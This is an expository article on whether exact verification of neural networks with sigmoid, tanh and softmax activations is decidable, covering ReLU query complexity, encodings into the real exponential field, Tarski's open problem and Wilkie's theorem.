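# Decidability of verifying neural networks with sigmoid and tanh activations

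## What does it mean to decide a verification question exactly?

Verifying a neural network means trying to prove that the trained network produces no forbidden output on any input from a given region. Testing cannot prove this, because the region usually contains infinitely many inputs. An algorithm can correctly settle every such question for networks with ReLU activations. Nobody knows whether one exists for networks that use sigmoid or tanh, and the search for one leads to an open problem in logic about the real numbers and the exponential function.

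### Networks and queries

A feedforward neural network is a chain of layers, each of which passes its output to the next. A layer takes a list of numbers x, multiplies it by a matrix A of weights, adds a list b of biases and applies a fixed function f, the activation function, to every entry, which gives f(Ax + b). A neuron is the part of a layer that computes a single entry of the output. Bollig's lecture notes *Verification of Neural Networks* (2026), like most of the theory, assume that all weights and biases are rational numbers, since an algorithm can only read a network that has a finite description. The inputs, however, can be any real numbers.

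ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, is the function max(0, x): zero for negative x, and x itself otherwise. The sigmoid σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) climbs smoothly from 0 to 1. Its relative tanh(x) = (e^(2x) − 1)/(e^(2x) + 1) has the same S-shape but runs from −1 to 1. The last layer often applies no activation at all, or in the usual terminology the identity. A small example from Bollig's notes has two inputs, three ReLU neurons and one output:

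N(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂).

The last two terms always add up to x₂, so the network computes the larger of its two inputs.

A verification query consists of a network, an input region and an output region. Wurm (2024), in *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks*, describes both regions by systems of linear inequalities with rational coefficients, and asks whether some real input in the input region has its output in the output region. For a safety check, the output region holds the forbidden outputs, so "yes" means that a counterexample exists and "no" means that the network is safe. To check the robustness of an image classifier, for example, the input region holds every image whose pixels each differ by at most some ε from those of one correctly classified image, and the output region holds the outputs in which a wrong class scores higher than the right one. Before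 2020, each verification tool had its own query format. A common format called VNN-LIB has since replaced them and is used in the field's annual competition, according to *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026).

A verifier is sound if it never certifies a network that can produce a forbidden output. It is complete if it also certifies every network that cannot produce one. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, because a program that always answers "unknown" is sound. Many practical tools are sound but incomplete because they replace the network with a simpler over-approximation. When the over-approximation includes a forbidden output, these tools cannot determine whether the network itself can produce one.

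Exact verification asks for soundness and completeness together, over the real numbers and with no error tolerance. If the forbidden outputs are those of at least 1, then a network whose largest output is exactly 1 is unsafe, and a network whose largest output falls short of 1 by 10^(−1000) is safe. (Computers that run networks round their numbers, which makes verification of the running program a somewhat different question.)

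### Queries as sentences

Mathematicians study such questions using formulas of first-order logic. These formulas combine variables and constants with addition and multiplication, compare the results with = or <, and join the comparisons with "and", "or" and "not". They can also contain the quantifiers ∃ ("there is") and ∀ ("for all"), which in first-order logic range only over numbers, not over sets or functions. A variable is quantified if a quantifier applies to it and free otherwise. In ∃y (y·y = x), the variable x is free, so whether the formula is true depends on the value of x. Over the real numbers, it is true exactly when x ≥ 0. A formula with no free variables is called a sentence. For example, ∀x ∃y (y·y = x) is a sentence, and it is false over the real numbers because −1 has no real square root.

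Whether a first-order sentence is true can depend on which numbers its variables range over. For example, ∃x (x·x = 2) is true in the real numbers but false in the rationals. A structure is a set of numbers with operations and relations on it, and the theory of a structure is the set of all first-order sentences true in that structure. The real field is the structure of the real numbers with addition, multiplication and order.

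An existential sentence has the form "there exist numbers that satisfy these equations and inequalities", with no "for all". A verification query is the existential sentence "there exist an x in the input region and a y in the output region with y = N(x)". The network is safe exactly when this sentence is false, so an algorithm that decides existential sentences also decides safety. Some other properties need both "for all" and "there exist". For example, the statement that a network can produce every possible output is ∀y ∃x (N(x) = y).

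### Degrees of decidability

A problem is decidable if some algorithm halts with the correct yes-or-no answer on every instance, however long it takes. Presburger arithmetic, the theory of the natural numbers with addition and order, is decidable. Adding multiplication makes the theory undecidable, which means that no algorithm answers correctly on every sentence. Bollig credits this result to Gödel.

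Semi-decidability lies in between. A problem is semi-decidable if some algorithm halts on every yes-instance but may run forever on no-instances. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026), in *Iterated Narrow Networks*, give an example made of nothing but ReLU. They take a network with four inputs and four outputs, at most four neurons to a layer, and feed its output back in as the next input, over and over. The question is whether some starting point in one box ever leads to a point in another box. An algorithm can check whether one round suffices, then two rounds, then three, and each check is an ordinary ReLU query. If the target is reachable the search ends. If it is not, the search never ends, and Bournez and colleagues prove that no cleverer method avoids this in general, because such a network can imitate any computer program step by step. The problem is therefore semi-decidable and undecidable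 at once. (Had the no-instances also been semi-decidable, running both searches side by side would have decided everything.)

A decidable problem can still be intractable, meaning that every algorithm for it takes an impractical amount of time on some instances. Verifying the same iterated network is an example when the query includes a limit on the number of rounds, written in binary. Twenty binary digits can express a limit of a million rounds, and each further digit doubles the number. Bournez and colleagues prove that this version is complete for the class NEXP. By a standard theorem of complexity theory, no NEXP-complete problem has a polynomial-time algorithm, which is an algorithm whose running time grows at most like a fixed power of the length of the instance.

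### Why ReLU queries are decidable

Trying out inputs does not work as a decision method, since there are infinitely many of them and most real numbers have no finite description. This caused a slip in a 2017 proof by Katz and colleagues, who built the early complete verifier Reluplex. They argued that ReLU queries belong to NP, the class of problems in which every yes-instance has a short certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time. Their certificate was an input, to be checked by running the network and looking at the output. In *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2022) objected that the argument did not limit how many digits the input needs. They accepted the result and repaired the proof by using a different certificate.

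ReLU consists of two straight pieces, so instead of an input one can guess, for each neuron, which piece it is on. A neuron that computes ReLU(z) then contributes one of two sets of linear conditions:

- if it is active, z ≥ 0 and its value is z;
- if it is inactive, z ≤ 0 and its value is 0.

Together with the inequalities for the input and output regions, these conditions form a linear program, a system of linear equations and inequalities that algorithms can solve in polynomial time. The answer to the query is "yes" exactly when at least one guess gives a linear program that has a solution. A deterministic algorithm can try all 2ⁿ combinations for n neurons, so the problem is decidable.

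The network above, which computes the larger of two numbers, is safe if both inputs are between 0 and 1 and outputs of at least 3/2 are forbidden. When the neurons for x₁ − x₂ and x₂ are active and the neuron for −x₂ is inactive, the output simplifies to x₁. The linear program for this combination has no solution, because x₁ would have to be both at most 1 and at least 3/2. The other seven combinations have no solution either. If the threshold is lowered to exactly 1, x₁ = 1 becomes a solution and the answer changes to "yes". This equality case can still be decided exactly, because a solvable linear program with rational coefficients and non-strict inequalities always has a rational solution whose size is polynomial in the size of the program. Sälzer and Lange use this fact to supply the limit on the number of digits that was missing from the 2017 argument.

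ReLU queries are also NP-complete, which means that every problem in NP reduces to them in polynomial time. The proof encodes 3-SAT, the problem of choosing true or false for each variable so that every clause in a list is satisfied, where each clause is an "or" of three variables or negated variables. In the version that Bollig presents, each variable becomes an input r, and the network computes ReLU(r − ½) + ReLU(½ − r) − ½, which is zero only when r is 0 or 1. Requiring that output to be zero therefore restricts r to two values, which stand for false and true. A clause on r₁, r₂ and r₃ becomes 1 − ReLU(1 − r₁ − r₂ − r₃), which is 0 if all three are 0 and 1 if any of them is 1. For a negated variable, 1 − r replaces r. The sum over all clauses can reach the number of clauses only if some assignment satisfies them all. Sälzer and Lange show that the problem is NP-hard even for networks with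 one hidden layer and a single output. So unless P = NP, which few experts expect, every complete verifier for ReLU networks takes more than polynomial time on some queries.

*Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) generalizes the guess-and-solve argument. A short quantifier-free formula that uses addition, but no products of variables, can describe a ReLU network and all its neuron values. Any first-order property of the network's inputs and outputs then becomes a sentence about real addition, and Sontag (1985) showed how the complexity of deciding such sentences depends on how often ∃ and ∀ alternate. Asking whether some hidden trigger fools the network on all inputs involves one alternation, while plain verification involves none, so the trigger question is harder under the usual assumptions but still decidable.

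### Tarski's theorem and polynomial activations

Verification is still decidable when the activation is a polynomial such as x² or x³ − x, even though it has no straight pieces to guess. This follows from the decidability of the theory of the real field, which Alfred Tarski proved in work published in 1948. He showed that one algorithm determines the truth of every first-order sentence built from addition, multiplication and order on the real numbers.

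Tarski's method is quantifier elimination, which replaces a formula containing a quantifier with an equivalent formula without one. In school algebra, for example, ∃x (x² + bx + c = 0) holds exactly when b² − 4c ≥ 0, a condition that does not contain x. Tarski showed how to do this for every formula of the real field. Applying the procedure repeatedly to a sentence removes all the variables and leaves comparisons between particular numbers, which a computer can check by arithmetic.

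If p is a polynomial with rational coefficients, a neuron with activation p contributes the equation y = p(a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ + b). The whole query is then an existential sentence over the real field, and Tarski's algorithm decides it, even when an output exactly equals a threshold. The algorithm also handles activations made of finitely many polynomial pieces with rational breakpoints, since the formula can join the cases for each piece with "or".

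Decidability here depends on the variables ranging over the reals. Whether a polynomial equation has an integer solution is Hilbert's tenth problem, which is undecidable. This does not contradict the decidability of the real field, because no formula in the language of that field defines the set of integers.

Decidability again does not guarantee a fast algorithm. No fixed tower of exponentials bounds the running time of Tarski's original algorithm, though later methods decide arbitrary sentences in doubly exponential time. Existential sentences are easier and have their own complexity class, ∃R (pronounced "exists R"). *The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class* (Schaefer, Cardinal and Miltzow, 2024) defines it as the class of all problems that reduce in polynomial time to deciding existential sentences about the real field. ∃R contains NP and, by a theorem of Canny, lies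 inside PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. Most researchers think that ∃R is strictly larger than NP, though nobody has proved it. Membership in NP would require short certificates, and solutions are hard to use as such because they may be irrational, or so large that writing them down takes exponentially many digits.

Verification queries for networks with polynomial activations lie in ∃R, and they are ∃R-complete when the activation is squaring. Squaring neurons can multiply, because uv = ½((u + v)² − u² − v²), so a network of them can compute any list of polynomials. Deciding whether all its outputs can be zero at once is a standard ∃R-complete problem. Multiplying unknowns takes a problem from linear programming to ∃R-completeness. Wurm finds that this happens even in networks with no activation function if the weights are also unknown, for example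 because a memory fault may have altered them. Each weight then multiplies an unknown input, which makes verification ∃R-complete.

### Why the sigmoid escapes both arguments

Sigmoid and tanh contain e^x, and e^x satisfies no polynomial equation. More precisely, apart from the zero polynomial there is no polynomial P in two variables with P(x, e^x) = 0 for all x. To see why, suppose there were one, and sort it by powers of e^x:

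p₀(x) + p₁(x)e^x + … + p_d(x)e^(dx) = 0, with p_d not the zero polynomial.

If we divide by e^(dx) and let x grow, every term except p_d(x) shrinks to zero, because an exponential outgrows any polynomial. Then p_d(x) would also have to shrink to zero, which no nonzero polynomial does.

Like e^x, the sigmoid satisfies no polynomial equation, because e^x = σ(x)/(1 − σ(x)) and a polynomial equation for σ would give one for e^x. The same argument works for tanh, using e^(2x) = (1 + tanh(x))/(1 − tanh(x)). It also holds when x is restricted to a short interval, because these functions are analytic and an equation that held on an interval would hold everywhere. A sigmoid neuron therefore has no linear pieces to guess. No formula of the real field can describe it either, even with quantifiers, because every function that such a formula defines satisfies a polynomial equation.

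The sigmoid can turn a rational input into a number that is not a root of any nonzero polynomial with rational coefficients. For example, it maps 1 to e/(1 + e). Wurm warns that with such activations it might even be impossible to determine which of a network's two outputs is larger. Neither linear programming nor Tarski's theorem covers this comparison. Stating a sigmoid query requires a language that includes e^x. Tarski asked whether the theory of the real numbers in that language is decidable, and nobody has answered the question.

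## How does a network with sigmoid, tanh or softmax become a formula with exponentials?

The real exponential field, R_exp, is the field of real numbers with the function e^x added. Its formulas have no division, but sigmoid, tanh and softmax are fractions. The translation therefore multiplies out the denominators and gives every intermediate value of the network its own variable. Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues introduced this translation in *Verisig* (2018), a paper about verifying physical systems, such as quadrotors, that neural networks control. Isac, Zohar and colleagues restated it more simply in *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (2023) and credited them.

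### Sigmoid and tanh neurons

Two equations describe each neuron. Let z stand for the weighted sum of its inputs plus the bias, known as the pre-activation, and y for its output. The first equation is linear:

z = a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ + b.

The second equation describes the activation. The sigmoid σ(z) also equals e^z/(e^z + 1), and multiplying y = e^z/(e^z + 1) by the denominator gives

(e^z + 1)·y = e^z.

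Since e^z + 1 is never zero, this step neither adds nor removes solutions, and for each z the only y that satisfies the equation is σ(z). For tanh, the same step gives

(e^z + e^(−z))·y = e^z − e^(−z).

Bollig writes (e^(2z) + 1)·y = e^(2z) − 1 instead, which is the same equation multiplied by e^z. Because tanh(z) = 2σ(2z) − 1, changing the weights and biases turns any tanh network into a sigmoid network that computes the same function. An algorithm for sigmoid queries would therefore handle tanh queries too.

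If the language has only the constants 0 and 1, as it does in *Verisig*, we can write integers as sums of ones and represent the product of a weight 3/4 and an input x by a new variable t with 4t = 3x. *Verisig* instead multiplies the denominators of all the weights together and rescales every layer by the product. This is correct, but it can give each coefficient about as many digits as all the denominators combined.

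Many networks mix activations. A ReLU neuron needs no exponential, because it can be described by linear conditions for its active and inactive cases, joined by "or". Isac and colleagues write the ReLU condition as "y = z exactly when z > 0, and y = 0 exactly when z ≤ 0". Taken literally, this has no solution at z = 0, because the first half rules out y = 0 and the second half requires it. The slip is easy to repair and does not affect their theorem. But if every counterexample to a safety claim gave some ReLU neuron an input of exactly 0, an exact verifier using this formula would wrongly conclude that the network is safe.

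Logarithms can also be written with exponentials, since y = ln(w) is equivalent to e^y = w. Isac and colleagues use this for NLReLU, the activation ln(ReLU(z) + 1). SiLU and softplus can also be expressed in R_exp with one or two such equations, but GELU does not fit this pattern because its definition contains an integral.

### Softmax

A classifier with n classes usually ends by computing n numbers z₁, …, zₙ, called logits, and turning them into probabilities with the softmax function:

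yᵢ = e^(zᵢ)/(e^(z₁) + … + e^(zₙ)).

Each output depends on all the logits, so softmax cannot be encoded one output at a time as sigmoid can. The translation introduces one exponential for each logit and one variable s for their sum:

- uᵢ = e^(zᵢ), for each i;
- s = u₁ + … + uₙ;
- s·yᵢ = uᵢ, for each i.

The sum s is always positive, so we can again multiply by it without changing the formula's meaning. Introducing s also keeps the formula short. Without s, the whole sum would appear once for every output, and a classifier with 1,000 classes would need a million terms instead of a few thousand.

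Some queries do not need the final softmax. The exponential function is increasing, so the class with the largest logit also has the largest probability. To check only whether a wrong class can score higher than the right one, we can compare the logits directly. If the rest of the network is ReLU, this is an ordinary ReLU query. Exponentials are needed again when the query involves a probability. With two classes, the probability y₁ is at least 9/10 exactly when the logits satisfy z₁ − z₂ ≥ ln 9, and ln 9 is not a root of any nonzero polynomial with rational coefficients.

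### The formula for a whole network

To translate a whole query, one joins the equations for all neurons with "and", adds the conditions on the inputs and outputs, and puts ∃ in front of every variable, which gives an existential sentence. This sentence has far more variables than the network has inputs, but the input values determine all the others, because the equations fix the first layer, then the second, and so on to the output. The sentence is therefore true exactly when some allowed input produces an output in the output region.

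Ivanov and colleagues allow any formula of the real field to define the two regions, not only boxes or systems of linear inequalities, so the input region could be a ball around a given image. If a formula contains quantifiers, Tarski's elimination procedure removes them first, so the query stays existential. A query can also involve several networks. To ask whether two networks ever disagree, one writes the equations for both with the same input variables and requires the outputs to differ.

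The length of the formula grows linearly with the size of the network, if size includes the connections and the digits of the weights. Isac and colleagues define size as the number of neurons, but each neuron in a fully connected layer has a weight for every neuron in the layer before it, and each weight adds a term. For example, a network with 100 inputs, three hidden layers of 100 sigmoid neurons each and one output has 30,100 weights, which all appear in linear equations. Only 300 equations contain an exponential, one for each sigmoid neuron.

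The separate variables keep the growth linear. Without them, one would have to substitute the expressions for each layer into the next. The output of the same network would then contain 100 third-layer expressions, each containing 100 second-layer expressions, each containing 100 first-layer expressions. That makes a million copies of first-layer expressions, and every further layer would multiply the number by 100.

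The translation shows that verifying sigmoid networks is no harder than deciding existential sentences of R_exp. Proving that it is equally hard would require a reduction in the opposite direction. Researchers in other fields have used R_exp in the same way. *On the Existential Theory of the Reals Enriched with Integer Powers* (2025) lists problems about dynamical systems, automata, stochastic games and differential privacy alongside neural network verification.

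### A running example

Consider a network with one input x, two sigmoid neurons and one output:

f(x) = σ(2x − 1) − σ(x).

The first neuron has weight 2 and bias −1, and the second has weight 1 and bias 0. The output layer subtracts the second neuron's value from the first. The input region is the interval from 0 to 1, and the forbidden outputs are those of at least 0. The query is therefore: is f(x) ≥ 0 for some x in [0, 1]? With z₁ and z₂ for the pre-activations, y₁ and y₂ for the values of the neurons and y for the output, it becomes the sentence

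∃x ∃z₁ ∃z₂ ∃y₁ ∃y₂ ∃y such that

- 0 ≤ x and x ≤ 1,
- z₁ = 2x − 1,
- z₂ = x,
- (e^(z₁) + 1)·y₁ = e^(z₁),
- (e^(z₂) + 1)·y₂ = e^(z₂),
- y = y₁ − y₂,
- y ≥ 0.

Only the fourth and fifth lines go beyond linear arithmetic. Without them, the sentence would be a linear program. This query is simple enough to settle by hand, but a verifier needs a method that works for every sentence of this form.

### Attention and layer normalization

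Transformers, the networks behind current language models, also multiply unknowns together and take square roots. Neither operation requires anything beyond the real field.

A transformer processes a sequence of vectors, one for each position in the text. As Bollig describes it, an attention head applies three matrices to these vectors to produce queries, keys and values. To update one position, it computes a score for each position i,

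aᵢ = (q₁kᵢ₁ + … + q_d kᵢ_d)/√d,

where q is the query, kᵢ is the key at position i and d is their length. Softmax turns the scores into weights p₁, p₂, …, and the output is the sum of the values with these weights. The score is a polynomial in the unknowns, divided by a constant. If that constant is irrational, as √128 is, the formula describes it by c·c = 128 and c > 0. The weighted sum is again a polynomial. Only the softmax in between requires e^x.

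Layer normalization shifts and rescales a vector x₁, …, xₙ so that its entries have mean 0 and variance close to 1. With m for the mean, r for the square root and a small positive constant ε that prevents division by zero, the equations are

- n·m = x₁ + … + xₙ;
- n·(r² − ε) = (x₁ − m)² + … + (xₙ − m)², and r > 0;
- r·yᵢ = xᵢ − m, for each i.

The condition r > 0 selects the positive square root. In practice, a learned scale and shift follow. These are constants after training, so they add only linear equations.

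A function is definable in a structure if some formula of that structure describes its graph. In *Every Feedforward Neural Network Definable in an o-Minimal Structure*, Kratsios, Cousins and colleagues (2026) prove that linear layers and polynomial maps are definable in the real field and that softmax attention weights are definable in R_exp. Composing definable functions gives another definable function, so a network can be translated piece by piece.

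The translation works only for a fixed sequence length, because a formula has a fixed number of variables. A recurrent network, which feeds part of its result back in as it reads a sequence, therefore needs a separate formula for each length. Bollig proves that when the length is not fixed, no algorithm of any kind can always tell whether some sequence of symbols brings the output of a recurrent network with ReLU neurons and a sigmoid output to at least ½.

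### Bounded inputs need only a bounded exponential

Most verification queries restrict each input to a bounded interval, so the formula needs e^z only for z between −M and M, where M is a number known before the verifier starts. If every input xᵢ lies between −Bᵢ and Bᵢ, a pre-activation in the first layer is at most |a₁|B₁ + … + |aₙ|Bₙ + |b| in absolute value. Sigmoid outputs lie between 0 and 1, so the weights and biases alone bound the pre-activations in the layers after them. ReLU outputs can be larger, but the bounds for one layer can still be used to compute bounds for the next. In the running example, z₁ lies between −1 and 1, and z₂ between 0 and 1.

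Logicians usually fix one standard interval. *On the elementary theory of the real exponential field* (Berarducci and Gallinaro, 2026) defines the restricted exponential, written E here, as the function that equals e^x for −1 < x < 1 and 0 everywhere else. Repeated squaring extends this to larger arguments, because e^z is the square of e^(z/2). If no pre-activation exceeds 1,000 in absolute value, for example, then z/1024 lies between −1 and 1, and squaring E(z/1024) ten times gives e^z. The running example needs one squaring because its first pre-activation, z₁, can be exactly −1 or 1, where E is 0. The formula must therefore use E(z₁/2)² in place of e^(z₁).

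(Isac and colleagues use the name "restricted exponential" for a different function, e^(1/(1+x²)). Its exponent always lies between 0 and 1, so it too uses only a bounded piece of the exponential.)

The restriction puts these queries in a smaller structure, but nobody has proved that the theory of that structure is decidable either. *On Decidability of Time-bounded Reachability in CTMDPs* (2020), a paper about random processes in continuous time, relies on a theorem of Macintyre and Wilkie. They showed that the theory of the real field with the exponential and trigonometric functions on bounded domains is decidable if Schanuel's conjecture, an unproved statement about exponentials of complex numbers, is true. Deciding the restricted theory is no easier than deciding the full one, because Macintyre and Wilkie also showed, as Isac and colleagues note, that an algorithm for the real field with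 the restricted exponential would yield one for all of R_exp.

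## What did Tarski ask about exponentiation, and what did Wilkie prove?

In 1948 Tarski asked whether an algorithm can decide every first-order sentence about the real numbers with exponentiation (R_exp). Alex Wilkie proved in 1991 that every formula of R_exp is equivalent to an existential one. His theorem limits how erratically a sigmoid network can behave, but it does not answer Tarski's question.

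### Tarski's question

Tarski proved his theorem about the real field in the early 1930s but published it much later. The University of California Press's description of *A Decision Method for Elementary Algebra and Geometry* says the research began in 1930. Hermann, a Paris publisher, planned to publish the work in 1939, but the war prevented it and only the page proofs survived. The RAND Corporation revived the project in 1948, partly because a decision method might lead to a decision-making machine.

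In a discussion of related problems, Tarski lists the decision problem for the system with exponentiation as open and comments on its potential interest. Haskell (2012) quotes the passage in *Model Theory of Analytic Functions*. Tarski asked about all first-order sentences, not only the existential ones that express verification queries.

For the real field, Tarski's algorithm produces each quantifier-free formula together with a proof that it is equivalent to the original, as van den Dries explains in *Alfred Tarski's elimination theory for real closed fields* (published online in 2014). The proof uses only the axioms for real closed fields, a short list of basic facts such as "every positive number has a square root" and "every polynomial of odd degree has a root". With e^x in the language, a formula may have no quantifier-free equivalent, and nobody has a list of axioms that is known to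 be sufficient.

### Why quantifier elimination fails

The standard counterexample goes back to the analyst W. F. Osgood, who found it in the early twentieth century while studying analytic functions. Lou van den Dries applied it to Tarski's problem in the 1980s. Macintyre and Marker (1997), in *A failure of quantifier elimination*, write it as the formula

y > 0 and ∃w (w·y = x and z = y·e^w).

The variable w has to equal x/y, so for positive y the formula describes the surface z = y·e^(x/y). The formula uses w because the language of R_exp has no division.

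Suppose some formula without quantifiers described the same surface. It would combine comparisons between expressions built from x, y and z by addition, subtraction, multiplication and exponentiation. Every such expression is analytic on all of three-dimensional space, meaning that near each point it equals a convergent power series. This leads to a contradiction in four steps.

1. Write the formula as a list of alternatives joined by "or", each consisting of one equation F = 0 and some strict inequalities. (Several equations f = 0, g = 0 combine into f² + g² = 0.) If F were zero everywhere, an alternative that holds at one point would hold on a small ball around it, and a surface contains no ball. So we can discard the alternatives that never hold, and multiply the functions F from the rest. The product P is an analytic function that is zero on the whole surface but not zero everywhere.
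2. Substitute x = ty. On the surface, z is then y·e^t, so P(ty, y, y·e^t) = 0 for every t and every positive y.
3. Expand P as a power series around the origin and group the terms by degree, P = P₀ + P₁ + P₂ + …, where every term of P_d has degree d. Each P_d then contributes a factor y^d, which gives P₀ + y·P₁(t, 1, e^t) + y²·P₂(t, 1, e^t) + … = 0 for all small positive y. A power series in y can only do this if every coefficient is zero, so P_d(t, 1, e^t) = 0 for every d and every t.
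4. This is a polynomial equation between t and e^t. As the argument about e^x and polynomials showed, the only such equation is the trivial one, so every P_d is the zero polynomial. Then P is zero near the origin and, being analytic, zero everywhere, which contradicts step 1.

The argument uses only the fact that the functions in the language are analytic everywhere, so adding symbols for sigmoid or tanh, or replacing e^x with one of them, would not give quantifier elimination. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Model theory of the real exponential function* states that adding everywhere-analytic functions to the real field preserves quantifier elimination only if each function is semialgebraic, meaning that polynomial equations and inequalities describe its graph.

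Adding a division symbol would eliminate the quantifier from Osgood's formula, but not from every formula. Macintyre and Marker study the formula ∃z (e^(e^z) = x and y = z·e^z), which describes the curve y = ln x · ln(ln x) for x > 1. They prove that its quantifier cannot be eliminated even if the language includes e^x, all real powers of x and every analytic function restricted to a box. Adding a logarithm symbol eliminates it immediately. In 1997 it was still unknown whether e^x and the logarithm together are enough to eliminate quantifiers from all formulas of R_exp, and Macintyre and Marker expected that they are not.

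Tarski's algorithm has to eliminate every quantifier in a sentence, so a single one that resists is enough to stop it.

### Sets made of finitely many intervals

Since the method did not carry over, van den Dries looked for properties of the real field that might still hold after e^x was added. Tarski had noticed that every set of real numbers definable in the real field is a finite union of points and intervals. A set is definable if some formula is true of exactly its members, and the formula may mention particular real numbers (parameters). Haskell recounts that van den Dries showed, in a lecture at the Logic Colloquium of 1982, that this property alone has strong consequences in higher dimensions. For example, it implies that every definable function of one variable is continuous except at finitely many points.

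Anand Pillay and Charles Steinhorn, joined by Julia Knight, then noticed that these consequences do not depend on other facts about the real numbers. They called an ordered structure o-minimal, short for order-minimal, if every definable set of its elements is a finite union of points and intervals, where intervals can be infinitely long. The order alone defines all such sets, so the structure's other operations add no new sets on the line, though they usually add many in the plane and in higher dimensions.

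The real field with the sine function fails this test because the formula sin x = 0 defines the multiples of π, an infinite set of isolated points. The real field with sine restricted to a bounded interval passes, because the restricted function oscillates only finitely many times.

A formula in one variable that uses the exponential function but no quantifiers defines a set made up of finitely many intervals and points. For example, if p is a polynomial of degree d, the equation e^x = p(x) has at most d + 1 solutions, because the (d + 1)th derivative of e^x − p(x) is e^x, which is never zero, and by Rolle's theorem a function has at most one more zero than its derivative. The set where e^x > p(x) therefore consists of at most d + 2 intervals. This argument does not cover formulas with quantifiers, and since quantifier elimination fails, some of those cannot be reduced to quantifier-free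 ones.

In 1968 Andrei Gabrielov proved a geometric theorem that applies to R_an, the real field with all analytic functions restricted to boxes. The theorem means that the negation of an existential formula in the language of R_an is equivalent to another existential formula. Van den Dries deduced that R_an is o-minimal. Since R_an includes the restricted exponential, it covers sigmoid networks with bounded inputs. The case of the exponential function on the whole real line remained open.

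### Wilkie's theorem

Wilkie's preprint circulated in 1991, and the proof appeared in print five years later, in Wilkie's *Model Completeness Results for Expansions of the Ordered Field of Real Numbers* (1996). Suppose φ is any formula of R_exp with free variables x₁, …, x_m. Then there are a number n and a polynomial P with integer coefficients such that, for all real values of x₁, …, x_m, φ is true exactly when

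∃y₁ … ∃yₙ P(x₁, …, x_m, y₁, …, yₙ, e^(x₁), …, e^(x_m), e^(y₁), …, e^(yₙ)) = 0.

A structure is model complete if every formula is equivalent in it to an existential one. Abraham Robinson introduced the term. Quantifier elimination implies model completeness, so the real field, which has quantifier elimination, is model complete. R_exp is model complete but does not have quantifier elimination.

Turning an existential formula into a single equation is routine:

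- u < v becomes ∃z ((v − u)·z² = 1), since v − u must be positive for such a z to exist;
- u ≠ v becomes ∃z ((v − u)·z = 1);
- e^(e^x) becomes e^y together with the equation y = e^x;
- "f = 0 and g = 0" becomes f² + g² = 0, and "f = 0 or g = 0" becomes f·g = 0.

The hard part of the theorem is showing that the negation of an existential formula is equivalent to an existential formula. This is needed for "for all", because "for all t, P holds" means the same as "there is no t for which P fails".

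Take the formula ∀t (e^t ≥ x·t), which is true for some values of x and false for others. If x is negative, it fails, because x·t grows without limit as t goes to −∞ while e^t shrinks to zero. If x = 0 it holds. If x is positive, e^t − x·t is smallest at t = ln x, where it equals x − x·ln x, and this is at least 0 exactly when x ≤ e. The formula therefore means 0 ≤ x ≤ e. In the form of Wilkie's theorem it becomes

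∃u ∃v ∃w ((w − 1)² + (x − u²)² + (e^w − x − v²)² = 0),

where w has to be 1, x has to be a square and e − x has to be a square. The "for all" has disappeared, but finding the new formula took some calculus. Wilkie's theorem guarantees that such a formula exists even when nobody can do the calculus.

### The two stages of the proof

Wilkie's proof uses number systems larger than the reals. A model of the theory of R_exp is a structure that satisfies the same first-order sentences as R_exp. Some models contain numbers greater than every integer, since no first-order sentence rules them out. By a standard criterion, R_exp is model complete if, for any two models A and B with A inside B, every finite system of equations with coefficients from A that has a solution in B also has one in A. The equation x² = 2 has a solution in the reals but none in the rationals, which does not violate the criterion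 because the rationals are not a model of the theory.

Wilkie begins with a Pfaffian chain, which is a list of analytic functions G₁, …, G_l such that every partial derivative of each function is a polynomial in the variables, that function and the functions before it on the list. The exponential function is a chain of length one because it is its own derivative. The sigmoid and tanh are too, because σ′ = σ(1 − σ) and tanh′ = 1 − tanh². Wilkie restricts the functions to the box where all variables lie between 0 and 1, setting them to 0 outside it. He proves that the real field with these restricted functions is model complete, provided the language can express the coefficients of the polynomials. Gabrielov's theorem already gave an equivalent existential formula for every formula in this language, but the new formula could involve any restricted analytic function. Wilkie showed that the functions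 from the original chain are enough.

To prove this, he reduces every system to one with as many equations as unknowns, in which the determinant of the partial derivatives is not zero at the solution. Such solutions are isolated from one another, and a theorem of Askold Khovanskii limits their number. Wilkie must also rule out solutions in B that are larger than every number in A. Berarducci and Gallinaro explain that every function of one variable definable with restricted analytic functions is either eventually zero or grows like a constant times x^q for some rational q. Wilkie uses this regular growth and induction on the complexity of the equations to show that the solutions stay within bounds given by elements of A.

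The unrestricted exponential grows faster than any power of x, so this argument no longer applies. Wilkie remarks that ordinary methods of analysis seem of little use because the behaviour of e^x at infinity is too singular. He instead proves inequalities that limit how large the solutions of exponential equations can be, generalizing a result of Bernd Dahn for one variable. For example, if e^x = a·x³ for some positive a, taking logarithms gives x = ln a + 3·ln x. For x ≥ 20, 3·ln x is at most x/2, so x ≤ 2·ln a. Every solution is therefore less than 20 or at most 2·ln a, and any model containing a also contains 20 and 2·ln a. Wilkie used such bounds for systems in many variables to deduce the model completeness of R_exp from that of the real field with the restricted exponential.

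### Finitely many intervals for networks

Wilkie's theorem, combined with an earlier result of Khovanskii, implies o-minimality. By Wilkie's theorem, every definable set of real numbers consists of the first coordinates of the solutions to some equation P = 0 in several variables. Khovanskii had proved that the solution set of such an equation has finitely many connected pieces. Each piece projects onto a connected set of real numbers, which must be a point or an interval, so the definable set is a finite union of points and intervals.

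Wilkie later proved the same result without using model completeness. He published a test in 1999 that applies to the real field with any smooth functions added. The structure is o-minimal if, for each equation in these functions, a single number limits how many connected pieces its solution set can have in common with any line, plane or higher-dimensional flat space. Khovanskii's theory provides these limits for e^x. *Towards Trans-Exponential O-minimal Expansion of (ℝ, +, ·, 0, 1 <)* (2026) presents the test in detail.

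For any point p and direction d in a neural network's input space, the inputs p + t·d, for real t, form a line. The statement "the output at p + t·d lies in the output region" is a formula of R_exp with t as its free variable and the coordinates of p and d as parameters. Because R_exp is o-minimal, the values of t that make it true form finitely many intervals and points. For example, if an image is gradually brightened, a classifier built from sigmoid, tanh, ReLU or softmax layers can change its answer only finitely often, even if the brightness grows without limit, whereas a network with one sine neuron can change its answer infinitely often.

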